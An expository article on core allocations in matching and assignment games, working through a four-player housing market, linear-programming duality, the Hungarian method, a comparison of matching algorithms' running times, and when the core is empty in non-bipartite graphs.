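# Algorithms for fair core allocations in matching and assignment games, and how their running time grows with the graph

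## What is a core allocation, and why choose a fair one?

Cooperative game theory studies how people who make money together can divide it. One of its simplest models is the *matching game*, in which the players are the vertices, or points, of a graph. An edge is a line between two players, and its weight is the money those two can make as partners. Each player can have at most one partner, so the players together make the most when they form a *maximum-weight matching*, which is a set of pairs with no player in common and the largest possible total weight. A *core allocation* divides this total so that no group of players could make more than it receives by leaving and pairing up among themselves. There are usually infinitely many core allocations, and they can give the same player very different amounts.

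Such games arise wherever participants cooperate in pairs. *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* (Aziz and Csáji, 2026) gives the example of haulage firms, where one carrier can make another's delivery on its return trip. Another application is kidney exchange, in which a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another such patient. The survey *The Complexity of Matching Games* (Benedek, Biró and colleagues, 2022) was written with international exchanges in mind, a variant in which each player is a country with many patients. A country that gets fewer transplants than it could arrange alone has a reason to leave, and the whole programme may then collapse.

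### Buyers and sellers of houses

The two-sided version of the model, the *assignment game*, comes from Shapley and Shubik's 1971 paper *The Assignment Game I*, which describes a housing market where each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. Suppose a seller values his house at $200,000 and a buyer values it at $270,000. If they trade, their combined gain is $70,000, and the price only determines how they divide it. At $230,000, the seller gains $30,000 and the buyer gains $40,000. Shapley and Shubik also allowed *side payments*, which means that any player may give money to any other, whether or not the two trade. All that matters about a group is then the total it can make, because its members can share that total however they like.

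Two sellers and two buyers are enough to show most of the difficulties. Call the sellers u1 and u2 and the buyers v1 and v2, and count money in thousands of dollars. Together u1 and v1 can make 70, u2 and v2 can make 100, and u1 and v2 can make 110. Buyer v1 would not pay what u2 wants for his house, so there is no edge between them. (The weights come from Vazirani (2024), in *Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework*. Valuations that fit them: u1's house is worth 200 to u1, 270 to v1 and 310 to v2, while u2's house is worth 300 to u2, 400 to v2 and less than 300 to v1.)

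Pairing u1 with v1 and u2 with v2 gives a total gain of 70 + 100 = 170, more than any other matching. If u1 instead sells to v2, using the heaviest edge, the total is only 110 because u2 and v1 have nobody left to trade with.

Now some vocabulary. A *coalition* is any group of players, from one player up to the *grand coalition* of everybody. The *worth* of a coalition is the most money its members can make by themselves, which in a matching game is the weight of the best matching among them. An *allocation* divides the worth of the grand coalition among all the players. The *excess* of a coalition is the total its members receive minus its worth. (Some authors subtract the other way round.) In symbols, if x(S) is the total that coalition S receives and w(S) is its worth, the excess is x(S) − w(S), and the *core* is the set of allocations for which

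x(S) ≥ w(S) for every coalition S.

Many papers call a member of this set a "core imputation". Benedek and colleagues credit the formal definition to Donald Gillies in 1959.

The obvious way to divide 170 among four people is to give each of them 42.5. The excesses show what goes wrong, and how a very different allocation, (70, 60, 0, 40) in the order u1, u2, v1, v2, passes:

| Coalition | Worth | Excess if each gets 42.5 | Excess at (70, 60, 0, 40) |
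|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | 42.5 | 70 |
| u2 | 0 | 42.5 | 60 |
| v1 | 0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| v2 | 0 | 42.5 | 40 |
| u1, u2 | 0 | 85 | 130 |
| v1, v2 | 0 | 85 | 40 |
| u1, v1 | 70 | 15 | 0 |
| u2, v2 | 100 | −15 | 0 |
| u1, v2 | 110 | −25 | 0 |
| u2, v1 | 0 | 85 | 60 |
| u1, u2, v1 | 70 | 57.5 | 60 |
| u1, u2, v2 | 110 | 17.5 | 60 |
| u1, v1, v2 | 110 | 17.5 | 0 |
| u2, v1, v2 | 100 | 27.5 | 0 |
| everybody | 170 | 0 | 0 |

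Under the equal split, u1 and v2 receive 85 between them, but they would leave because they could make 110 by trading with each other. Splitting each sale evenly, for payoffs of (35, 50, 35, 50), fails for the same reason, since u1 and v2 again receive 25 less than they could make together.

### The core of the example is a triangle

Let a be what u1 receives and b what u2 receives. In a core allocation u1 and v1 together get at least 70, and u2 and v2 together get at least 100. There is only 170 to go round, so both pairs get exactly their minimum. That fixes the buyers' payoffs:

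u1 = a, v1 = 70 − a, u2 = b, v2 = 100 − b.

No money passes from one trading pair to the other. Shapley and Shubik found that this is true of every core allocation in every assignment game, even though the rules permit payments to third parties.

The pair that does not trade supplies the interesting condition. Together u1 and v2 must get at least 110, so a + (100 − b) ≥ 110, or

a − b ≥ 10.

Nobody can receive less than zero, which adds a ≤ 70 and b ≥ 0. Every other row of the table follows from these three inequalities. Drawn with a on one axis and b on the other, they enclose a triangle, and its corners are these:

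| a | b | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In terms of houses, u1 sells to v1 at a price between 210 and 270, and u2 sells to v2 at a price between 300 and 360. The condition a − b ≥ 10 holds exactly when v2 does at least as well buying u2's house as buying u1's at those prices.

At the allocation (70, 60, 0, 40), each seller gets the most they can get anywhere in the core, and each buyer gets the least. At (10, 0, 60, 100), each buyer gets the most and each seller the least. Shapley and Shubik proved that every assignment game has two such corners, even though the sellers compete with each other for customers. They called them the high-price corner and the low-price corner, and showed that no two points of the core are further apart. In their own example, with three houses and a total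 gain of $16,000, the sellers as a group get $12,000 at the high-price corner and $8,000 at the low-price corner. The difference is much larger in the four-player market, where the sellers get 130 of the 170 at the high-price corner and 10 at the low-price corner.

### What stability leaves open

Every point of the triangle is equally stable. At (70, 0, 0, 100), u2 sells his house for what it was worth to him and v1 pays what the house is worth to him, so neither gains anything from a trade that the best matching needs. Still, no coalition can object. As the top six rows of the table show, a single player has worth zero because nobody can trade alone, and so does any group drawn from one side of the market. Allocations are never negative, so the core conditions for these coalitions hold automatically. Shapley and Shubik wrote that the condition for the set of all sellers has no "bite". Vazirani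 concludes that an arbitrary core allocation does not guarantee fairness to any individual.

Vazirani also writes that such a player's profit can be "an arbitrary amount", which slightly overstates the range. In the example, u1 always gets at least 10 and v2 at least 40, because the edge between them requires that they get at least 110 together. Since v2 can get at most 100, at least 10 is left for u1, and since u1 can get at most 70, at least 40 is left for v2. An attractive alternative partner therefore protects a player's payoff. Players u2 and v1 have no such partner, so their payoffs can fall to zero.

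The amount of choice within the core varies between markets. Shapley and Shubik showed that when weights are drawn at random, the core typically has as many dimensions as the smaller side has players, so a market with fifty sellers and sixty buyers leaves fifty numbers to choose. When the goods are identical, there can be almost no choice. In a horse market they took from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, with eight sellers, ten buyers and identical horses, five horses are sold at one common price, which must lie between $21.00 and $21.50. Moving the price across that whole range shifts only $2.50 of a total gain of $57, so a fairness rule would make little difference. Some markets leave no choice at all. If 1,000 people each own a left shoe, 1,001 each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for €10, the only core allocation gives €10 to every owner of a left shoe and nothing to anybody else,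 so a rule that selects within the core cannot help the owners of right shoes.

Shapley and Shubik also made the more basic objection that the core accounts for what a coalition can achieve by itself but not for what it can prevent. The sellers acting together could stop every trade, which would be a powerful threat in real bargaining, but this threat has no effect on the core conditions. In the horse market, the sixth-strongest buyer, who would pay at most $21, buys nothing and gets nothing, even though the price could drop to $20 without him. He might reasonably ask the sellers to pay him to stay, but no core allocation includes such a payment.

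Stability is worth having, but it does not determine a single division, so somebody still has to choose a point in the triangle. Leaving that choice to software is a poor idea. The simplex method, a standard way to solve problems of this kind, moves from corner to corner of the set of feasible solutions and stops at one, and each of the three corners above leaves at least one player with nothing. There are several more deliberate rules, some based on individual payoffs and some on the excesses of coalitions.

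### Too many coalitions to check

The table for four players has fifteen rows. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one, so each extra player doubles the number. Thirty players form about a billion. A computer that checked a billion coalitions a second would need one second for 30 players, 18 minutes for 40, 13 days for 50 and 36 years for 60. This speed is optimistic, because the computer must solve a matching problem to find each coalition's worth before checking it. Testing an allocation by checking every coalition is therefore impractical beyond a few dozen players.

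In a matching game, an allocation with no negative payoffs is in the core if the two endpoints of every edge together receive at least the edge's weight. To see why, take the best matching among the members of any coalition. The weights of its edges add up to the coalition's worth. If every matched pair receives at least the weight of its edge, the coalition receives at least its worth, because the unmatched members' payoffs aren't negative. In the table, for example, the only negative entries belong to single edges. With 60 players, there are at most 1,770 edges to check, instead of 2⁶⁰ coalitions. In a footnote, Shapley and Shubik remarked on how odd it is that the core of a large market can be easier to compute than the list of worths that defines it.

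The shortcut makes it quick to test whether an allocation is stable, but it does not by itself find a stable allocation, and it helps less with fairness. A rule that compares the excesses of coalitions must again consider all of them, since a large coalition with a small positive excess may matter to the comparison even though no edge inside it is short. Aziz and Csáji give an algorithm for an older rule, which compares the fractions of their worth that coalitions receive. The worth of any one coalition is easy to find, but they name the exponential number of coalitions as their main obstacle.

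### How running time is measured

The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes in the worst case, as a function of the size of the input. The number of players n and the number of edges m describe the size of a matching game. A running time of O(n³) is at most some constant times n³.

Graphs with the same number of players can have very different numbers of edges. For example, with 10,000 players, half on each side, the graph has 25 million edges if everyone can trade with everyone on the opposite side, and is called *dense*. If each player has only ten possible partners, the graph has 50,000 edges and is called *sparse*. An algorithm that takes n × m steps needs 250 billion steps on the dense graph and 500 million on the sparse one, so a bound in terms of both n and m is more informative than one in terms of n alone.

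An algorithm is *polynomial* if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is not. By convention, a problem is called tractable if a polynomial algorithm solves it, but this distinction is crude because polynomial running times can differ greatly. With n = 10,000 and a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in about 17 minutes, while one that takes n⁴ steps needs 116 days.

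The running time can also depend on how many digits the weights have. A weight of 70.318842 takes more digits to write than a weight of 70, and some algorithms need more steps when the numbers are longer. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor always starts with two numbers, but the number of divisions grows with their length. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains the same effect for the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for *linear programming*, which means maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Longer numbers slow down each operation and also increase the number of operations. Computer scientists call such a method weakly polynomial.

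A *strongly polynomial* algorithm avoids this. The number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons it performs is at most a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, so for a matching game the bound depends only on n and m. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, add the condition that the numbers must not become too long during the computation. Without this condition, an algorithm could start from 2 and square the result n times, producing a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits after only n multiplications.

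Linear programming yields the core allocations of the assignment game. Éva Tardos showed in 1986 how to solve linear programs in strongly polynomial time when their inequalities have small whole-number coefficients, and the assignment game's coefficients are all 0 or 1. Whether every linear program has a strongly polynomial algorithm remained open for another forty years, and Dadush and colleagues still listed the question as unsolved in October 2026. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an algorithm on 24 November that settles it. The algorithm's running-time bound is polynomial in the size of the linear program, so the bound is still exponential in n when the program has one inequality for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

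Many papers on fair core allocations also describe their algorithms as *combinatorial*, which Vazirani defines as never calling a linear-programming solver. Such algorithms work directly on the graph, for example by finding matchings or shortest paths, and are appealing partly because their steps reveal something about the problem's structure. Being combinatorial is a separate property from being strongly polynomial. Aziz and Csáji's algorithm uses only matchings, shortest paths and network flows, but they claim no strongly polynomial bound for it. Tardos's method has such a bound for the assignment game, but it solves linear programs.

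## How is a core allocation found in a two-sided market?

The edge test requires an allocation as input. In the assignment game, finding the best matching also yields a core allocation with little extra computation. Shapley and Shubik showed this by writing the search for the best matching as a linear program.

### The matching program and its dual

For a seller i and a buyer j who could trade, let w(i,j) be the weight of their edge, and let y(i,j) be 1 if they trade and 0 if they do not. The best matching solves this program:

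maximize the sum of w(i,j) · y(i,j) over all edges,

where the y's on each player's edges add up to at most 1 and no y is negative.

The y's need not be whole numbers. Shapley and Shubik read y(i,j) as the fraction of house i that buyer j buys, so two buyers might each buy half of a house. In a two-sided market, selling fractions never makes more money than the best matching. Suppose some y's are fractions, and follow edges with fractional y's from player to player until the route closes into a cycle or cannot continue. Raise y on every other edge of the route and lower it on the rest by the same small amount. Either this change or its reverse keeps the total at least as high, and it can continue until some y on the route reaches 0 or 1. Repeating the step removes all the fractions without lowering the total. The argument works because every cycle in a two-sided graph has an even number of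 edges, so raised and lowered edges alternate all the way round.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program that bounds the first from the other side. The dual of the matching program puts a price x(i) on each player:

minimize the sum of x(i) over all players,

where x(i) + x(j) ≥ w(i,j) for every edge and no price is negative.

These prices apply to players, not houses. Prices that meet the conditions are said to *cover* the edges. Their sum is at least the weight of any matching, by the same argument as for the edge test. In the four-player market, the prices (110, 100, 0, 0) cover all three edges and add up to 210, so no matching can be worth more than 210.

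The best matching is worth only 170, so that bound is loose. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the lowest bound a cover can give equals the value of the best matching. Solymosi (2013), in *The nucleolus and other core allocations in assignment games*, credits this equality for matchings to the Hungarian mathematician Jenő Egerváry, who proved it in 1931, before linear programming existed.

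### Why the optimal duals are exactly the core

Shapley and Shubik proved that the core of an assignment game is exactly the set of optimal dual solutions. The proof has two short parts.

1. Take an optimal dual. By the duality theorem its prices add up to the worth of the grand coalition, so they are an allocation. No price is negative and every edge gets at least its weight, so the allocation passes the edge test and is in the core.
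2. Take a core allocation. Each single player is a coalition, so no payoff is negative. The two ends of each edge are also a coalition, so together they get at least the edge's weight. The payoffs therefore cover the edges. They add up to the worth of the grand coalition, and no cover can cost less than that, so they are an optimal dual.

The core of an assignment game is never empty, because a cover with the smallest total always exists. The dual has the same conditions as the edge test, one for each edge instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

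In *Lexicographic allocations and extreme core payoffs*, Núñez and Solymosi explain that a coalition's core condition follows from those of its parts if the coalition can make no more together than the parts can make separately. In an assignment game, this leaves only single players and pairs from opposite sides to check. They note that for many kinds of game, computing the core efficiently depends on having so few coalitions to check.

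In every core allocation, each pair in any best matching gets exactly its edge's weight, as in the four-player market. These weights add up to the whole total, so each unmatched player gets zero. These two facts are the *complementary slackness* conditions for the two programs. They imply that a player left out of at least one best matching gets nothing in any core allocation. In the market for shoes, where right shoes outnumber left shoes by one, each right-shoe owner is left out of some best matching, so they all get nothing.

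Vazirani also proves the converse. He calls a player *essential* if every best matching includes that player, and shows that each essential player gets a positive payoff in at least one core allocation. For edges, he shows that an edge in some best matching is *tight* in every core allocation, meaning that its two ends together get exactly its weight. If an edge is in no best matching, its ends get more than its weight in at least one core allocation. In the four-player market, u1 and v2 could make 110 together but never trade with each other. At (70, 0, 0, 100), they get a total of 170 from their partnerships with v1 and u2.

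### The Hungarian method

Harold Kuhn published an algorithm in 1955 that finds a best matching and an optimal dual together. He named it the Hungarian method after Egerváry and Dénes Kőnig, whose work it used. Kwok (2025), in *A Faster Algorithm for Maximum Weight Matching on Unrestricted Bipartite Graphs*, sets out a common version, which treats a missing edge as an edge of weight zero and starts from the side with fewer players. If that side is the sellers, the steps are these:

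1. **Vertex prices.** Give each seller a price equal to the weight of his heaviest edge, and give each buyer a price of zero. These prices cover every edge, though their total is usually too high.
2. **Tight edges.** Find the edges whose two prices add up to exactly their weight. Only these edges may enter the matching.
3. **Alternating tree.** Pick a seller without a partner and search outward from him. From a seller, the search follows any tight edge to a buyer. From a buyer who already has a partner, it goes back to that partner. The players reached form the tree.
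4. **Augmentation.** If the search reaches a buyer without a partner, switch the edges on the path that led there: those outside the matching enter it, and those inside leave. The matching gains one pair. Return to step 3 with the next seller.
5. **Price change.** If the search gets stuck, look at the edges from sellers in the tree to buyers outside it, and let δ be the smallest amount by which the two prices on such an edge exceed its weight. Lower every seller in the tree by δ and raise every buyer in the tree by δ. At least one new edge becomes tight, and the search continues.

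A price change keeps every edge covered. The sum of the prices on an edge inside the tree stays the same, because the fall at one end cancels the rise at the other. The sum rises on an edge from a seller outside the tree to a buyer inside it. It falls by δ on an edge from a seller inside to a buyer outside, but δ is defined to be small enough that the edge stays covered. When every seller has a partner, the matching contains only tight edges, and any buyer without a partner still has a price of zero. The prices then add up to the weight of the matching, so their total is the smallest possible and the matching has the maximum weight. This also proves Egerváry's theorem without linear programming.

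In the four-player market, the starting prices are (110, 100, 0, 0) in the order u1, u2, v1, v2. The tight edges run from u1 to v2 and from u2 to v2. The search from u1 finds v2 free and matches the two. The search from u2 also reaches v2, goes back to u1 and stops there, because u1's other edge is not tight. The tree now holds u1, u2 and v2, with v1 outside. The prices of u1 and v1 add up to 110 against an edge weight of 70, an excess of 40. For u2 and v1, who have no edge, the excess is 100. So δ is 40:

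| | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | Total | Tight edges | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 210 | u1–v2, u2–v2 | u1–v2 |
| After one price change | 70 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 170 | u1–v1, u1–v2, u2–v2 | u1–v1, u2–v2 |

The edge from u1 to v1 is now tight, which completes the path u2–v2–u1–v1. Seller u2 takes v2, seller u1 moves to v1, and the method stops at (70, 60, 0, 40), the corner of the core where prices are highest.

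The two sides are the same size, so the method can equally well start from the buyers. The prices are then (0, 0, 70, 110), and both buyers have a tight edge to u1. One price change of 10 gives (10, 0, 60, 100), which is the low-price corner. In terms of houses, this run is a small auction. The houses start at their owners' valuations of $200,000 and $300,000, and at those prices both buyers prefer u1's house. Its price rises to $210,000, where v2 is equally happy with the other one. Solymosi cites a 1986 result of Demange, Gale and Sotomayor that ascending auctions can always reach the lowest prices in the core. (Auction algorithms for large markets raise prices in fixed steps and accept a small error.)

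In every assignment game, the method ends at the corner of the core that is best for the side it starts from. When it starts from the sellers, the buyers' rising prices can be compared with their payoffs in any core allocation C. Suppose the next rise is about to lift some group S of buyers above what they get in C. The tree contains the partner of everyone in S and at least one more seller, the one from whom the search first entered S. All of these sellers have tight edges to S. The other buyers in the tree cost more in C than they do now, and the buyers outside the tree were already a worse deal, so in C each of these sellers could trade only with a member of S. But these sellers outnumber the buyers in S, which is impossible because C supports a best matching. No buyer's price can therefore rise above their payoff in C. This holds for every core allocation, so the buyers finish with the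 least that the core allows them, and the sellers with the most.

### The lattice and its two corners

Shapley and Shubik proved that all the sellers can get their highest core payoffs at once. Their proof combines two core allocations by giving each seller the larger of their two payoffs and each buyer the smaller. For example, (20, 10, 50, 90) and (70, 0, 0, 100) are both in the core of the four-player market, and their combination is (70, 10, 0, 90).

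The result is always another core allocation. For any edge, the buyer's payoff comes from one of the two original allocations, and the seller gets at least what he got in that allocation, so together they still get at least the edge's weight. For a matched pair, the two payoffs add up to the edge's weight in both original allocations, so the seller's larger payoff and the buyer's smaller one come from the same allocation, and the total payoff doesn't change. By the same argument, giving each seller the smaller payoff and each buyer the larger one also produces a core allocation, which in the example is (20, 0, 50, 100).

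A set with these two ways of combining its members is called a *lattice*. Repeatedly applying the first combination to core allocations that include each seller's best one produces the allocation where every seller gets his maximum. Repeatedly applying the second to core allocations that include each seller's worst one produces the allocation where every seller gets his minimum. Since the sellers' payoffs fix the buyers', a core allocation better for one seller is always worse for his partner.

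The Hungarian method, run from the appropriate side, is one of several ways to compute the corners. Vazirani instead finds a maximum-weight matching and then solves a linear program. The program requires the payoffs at the two ends of each matched edge to add up to exactly the edge's weight, and those at the ends of every other edge to add up to at least its weight. Maximizing the sellers' total payoff under these constraints gives the sellers' corner, and maximizing the buyers' total gives the buyers' corner.

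Shortest paths do the same job without a linear program. Once a best matching is known, every remaining core condition compares two sellers. Suppose seller k trades with buyer j, who also has an edge to seller i. The condition for that edge becomes

x(k) ≤ x(i) + w(k,j) − w(i,j).

We can treat this as a road from i to k of length w(k,j) − w(i,j). We then add a starting point, with a road to each matched seller whose length is the weight of his own trade and a road of length zero to each unmatched seller. The shortest distance to each seller is his highest payoff in the core. In the four-player market, the direct road to u1 has length 70. The direct road to u2 has length 100, but going through u1 is shorter, at 70 + (100 − 110) = 60. The distances 70 and 60 are the sellers' corner again. Swapping the roles of buyers and sellers gives the buyers' corner. *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee,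 Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the link between optimal duals and shortest distances to a 1960 work by Iri.

In the core, a player can get at most the amount by which the market's total would fall if that player left, because otherwise the others would do better without that player. Núñez and Solymosi's results imply that every player reaches this limit somewhere in the core, and by the lattice property all the players on one side reach it together, at one of the two corners. Without u1 the other three could make 100, so u1's limit is 170 − 100 = 70. Without u2 the others could make 110, so u2's limit is 60.

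An extreme corner is lopsided, but it can remove one side's incentive to misreport. Solymosi cites proofs by Demange in 1982 and Leonard in 1983 that if a market always picks the buyers' corner, no buyer can gain by misreporting what the houses are worth to them. Sellers can still gain by overstating their valuations. No rule that always picks a core allocation makes honest reporting the best choice for every buyer and seller.

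The core can have many other corners, such as (70, 0, 0, 100) in the example. Núñez and Solymosi find them by putting the players in a queue. The first player gets the highest payoff available in the core, the second gets the highest payoff still available given the first player's, and so on. In an assignment game, this procedure always produces a corner, and some queue produces each one. Putting u1 first and v2 second gives (70, 0, 0, 100).

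### How fast exact algorithms have become

The Hungarian method makes at most one search per seller. Each price change brings at least one new buyer into the tree, so a search needs at most n price changes. Finding δ by checking every edge takes up to n² steps per price change, for a total of O(n⁴). Kwok describes the standard remedy, which is to record the smallest excess on any edge from the tree to each buyer outside it. Finding δ then takes n steps, and the whole method takes O(n³).

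That bound is the same however few edges the graph has. Tomizawa in 1971 and Edmonds and Karp in 1972 showed that each search can be a shortest-path calculation on a graph with no negative lengths. Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast standard method for such graphs, repeatedly visits the nearest unvisited vertex. In 1987 Fredman and Tarjan introduced the Fibonacci heap, a data structure that speeds up finding that vertex and reduces the total time for a matching to O(mn + n² log n). This bound and the Hungarian method's O(n³) hold for any real weights, and both algorithms are strongly polynomial.

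Faster algorithms assume that the weights are whole numbers. A *scaling* algorithm first solves the problem using only the leading binary digits of the weights, then adds one digit at a time, repairing the solution after each addition. If N is the largest weight, the number of rounds grows with log N. Gabow and Tarjan reached O(m√n log(nN)) in 1989, and Duan and Su improved this slightly to O(m√n log N) in 2012. In *Scaling Algorithms for Weighted Matching in General Graphs*, Duan, Pettie and Su (2014) matched Gabow and Tarjan's bound for graphs that are not two-sided.

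The next advance came from work on a more general problem, *minimum-cost flow*, which is to send goods through a network at the lowest total cost without exceeding the capacity of any link. Matching is the special case in which each seller sends out at most one unit, each buyer accepts at most one, and a heavier edge has a lower cost. In 2022 Chen and colleagues solved minimum-cost flow in m^(1+o(1)) steps. The o(1) is a number that shrinks towards zero as the graph grows, so the running time exceeds m by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of m. Any algorithm has to read all m edges, so little theoretical improvement is left, but the extra factor may still be large for graphs of realistic size.

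Chen and colleagues used an *interior-point method*, which approaches the best solution through the interior of the set of feasible solutions rather than by improving a matching pair by pair. *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs* (Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes n^(2+o(1)) steps, the first combinatorial method to beat the bound of roughly mn that Goldberg and Tarjan reached in 1987. The algorithm replaces the network with one that has no directed cycles, solves the problem there approximately, and repeats until the errors are gone. It makes random choices and is correct with high probability. It is about as fast as Chen and colleagues' method on dense graphs, where m is close to n², but much slower on sparse ones.

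The table applies these bounds to the two markets of 10,000 players from the last section, with 50,000 edges in the sparse one and 25 million in the dense one. The largest weight is 1,000,000, enough to express amounts up to €10,000 in cents. The step counts ignore constant factors, so they show how the bounds grow but do not predict running times. The bounds from before 2026 are in Kwok's survey of the problem's history.

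| Year | Algorithm | Running time | Weights | Steps, sparse | Steps, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1955 | Hungarian method | n³ | any | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 1987 | Fredman and Tarjan | mn + n² log n | any | 1.8 billion | 250 billion |
| 1989 | Gabow and Tarjan | m√n log(nN) | whole numbers | 170 million | 83 billion |
| 2012 | Duan and Su | m√n log N | whole numbers | 100 million | 50 billion |
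| 2022 | Chen and colleagues | m^(1+o(1)) | whole numbers, at most a power of n | 50,000 × unknown factor | 25 million × unknown factor |
| 2026 | Haeupler and colleagues | n^(2+o(1)) | whole numbers | 100 million × unknown factor | 100 million × unknown factor |

Requiring whole-number weights matters little when the weights are money, since any amount can be expressed in whole cents. However, the bounds that contain log N are not strongly polynomial.

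Kwok's own algorithm is for markets where one side is much larger than the other. If the smaller side has s players, the algorithm takes O(min(s³ + m, sm + s² log s)) steps for any real weights. With a thousand buyers, a million houses and ten million edges, that is about a billion steps, compared with 30 billion under Fredman and Tarjan's bound. When the two sides are the same size, Kwok's bound is no better than theirs.

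A best matching alone is not a core allocation, so it matters whether an algorithm also returns the dual prices. The Hungarian method and its shortest-path versions keep exact prices throughout and finish with a core allocation. Scaling algorithms also keep prices but allow small errors on the edges, so the final prices can be slightly off even when the matching is exact. A flow algorithm may return only the flow, which gives the matching but not the prices.

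In all these cases, the shortest-path construction recovers exact prices from the matching. Edges can have negative lengths, so Dijkstra's algorithm can't be used directly. The Bellman–Ford algorithm handles negative lengths and takes O(mn) steps for any weights. For integer weights, a 2022 algorithm by Bernstein, Nanongkai and Wulff-Nilsen runs in time close to linear in m. Finding a core allocation therefore takes about as long as finding the best matching, even with the newest algorithms.

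Going from a core allocation back to the trades is easier, because the weights no longer matter. Any matching that uses only tight edges and includes every player with a positive payoff is a best matching. Finding one is a *maximum flow* problem, where the goal is to send as much as possible through a network, regardless of cost. Li and Wice (2026), in *Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM*, solve this problem in m^(1+o(1)) steps without the interior-point loop that earlier algorithms of this speed needed. Their method does not handle costs, so it cannot find a best matching directly from the weights.

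### Fast parallel algorithms without randomness

All these bounds count the steps of a single processor. Extra processors speed up the Hungarian method only to a limited extent, because each augmentation depends on the matching produced by the earlier ones. The class *NC* contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time (at most a fixed power of log n). Whether matching is in *NC* was an open question for decades, even for unweighted two-sided graphs. In June 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that it is.

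Limaye and Husfeldt (2026), in *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC*, explain the proof by starting with an older randomized method, which tests whether a graph has a *perfect matching*, one that includes every player. The method represents the graph as a table with a row for each seller and a column for each buyer, and puts a random number for each edge and a 0 elsewhere. It then computes the table's determinant, a sum with one nonzero term for each perfect matching. The determinant is zero if there is no perfect matching. Otherwise it is probably nonzero, because random numbers make the terms unlikely to cancel. The test is fast on parallel computers, which can calculate determinants quickly.

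The difficulty was preventing cancellation without random numbers. About a decade ago, Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf did this with a number of processors that grows like n^(log n), faster than any polynomial. Chatterjee and colleagues replace each 1 with a fixed rectangular block of numbers from the theory of error-correcting codes and add extra columns. The resulting matrix has full rank (none of its rows is a combination of the others) exactly when the graph has a perfect matching. Testing for a perfect matching takes time proportional to (log n)², and finding one takes time proportional to (log n)³.

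The proof also covers weighted matching if the weights are whole numbers no larger than some power of n. Chatterjee and colleagues multiply the block for each edge by a variable t raised to the power of the edge's weight. A determinant built from the matrix is then a polynomial in t, and its degree determines the weight of the best perfect matching. The weights must be bounded because the blocks grow in proportion to the largest weight. Finding a best matching that leaves some players out reduces to the perfect case. The paper also notes that shortest paths are in NC, so a core allocation can be computed in NC with the shortest-path construction, under the same restriction on the weights.

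With the parameters in the proof, even the four-player market, whose largest weight is 110, needs a matrix of about 28,000 by 28,000. *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (Kopparty and Saraf, 2026) gives a smaller matrix for testing whether an unweighted graph has a perfect matching, but the number of rows and columns still grows with the cube of the number of players. For a thousand sellers and a thousand buyers, the matrix is about two billion by two billion. In a comment on Limaye and Husfeldt's post, the complexity theorist Eric Allender wrote that, in his opinion, the result does not mean faster parallel programs in practice. He still considers it a major result because it removes the need for randomness from this problem, which researchers had tried to do for decades.

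## What if the graph is not two-sided?

Many partnerships, such as those in kidney exchange, have no buyers and sellers. Benedek and colleagues also give the example of a doubles tennis tournament, where any two compatible players can form a team. The graph can then contain an *odd cycle*, such as three players who could each team up with either of the others, and some games with odd cycles have no core allocation.

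The smallest case is a triangle in which each pair can make 1. Only one pair can form, so the worth of the grand coalition is 1. A core allocation would have to satisfy

x(i) + x(j) ≥ 1, x(j) + x(k) ≥ 1 and x(i) + x(k) ≥ 1.

Each player appears in two of these conditions, so adding them up shows that the three players together need at least 3/2, but they have only 1 to share. If i and j form a team and leave k with nothing, one of them gets at most 1/2, and k can offer that player more. Whichever pair forms next, the player left out can do the same.

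### When is the core empty?

In the triangle, fractional trades can achieve a higher total than the best matching, which is impossible in a two-sided market. If each pair plays together half of the time, every player is fully occupied and the total is 3/2. The earlier argument for removing fractions fails here because we cannot alternate between raising and lowering the fractions on the edges around an odd cycle.

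Let W be the weight of the best matching and F the weight of the best *fractional* matching, in which each player's shares add up to at most 1. F is at least W, because every matching is also a fractional one. In the 1990s Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi proved that the core is non-empty exactly when F = W. The edge test works in every graph, so the core allocations are the covers whose total is W. By duality, the smallest total a cover can have is F. If F = W, the core allocations are the covers with the smallest total, just as in the assignment game. If F is larger than W, every cover adds up to more than the players have to share, so the core is empty.

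Adding one edge to the four-player market can empty its core. Suppose the two sellers, u1 and u2, could make c together, say by renting both houses to a company instead of selling them. They then form a triangle with buyer v2. Giving each edge of the triangle a weight of one half makes a total of (110 + 100 + c)/2, or 105 + c/2, while the two house sales still make 170.

- If c is at most 130, the half-weighted triangle makes no more than 170 and the core is non-empty. It consists of the old core allocations that give the sellers at least c between them. At c = 130 only the sellers' corner, (70, 60, 0, 40), is left.
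- If c is between 130 and 210, the half-weighted triangle beats every matching and the core is empty.
- If c is 210 or more, the sellers' joint venture is at least as good as the half-weighted triangle, and the core is non-empty again.

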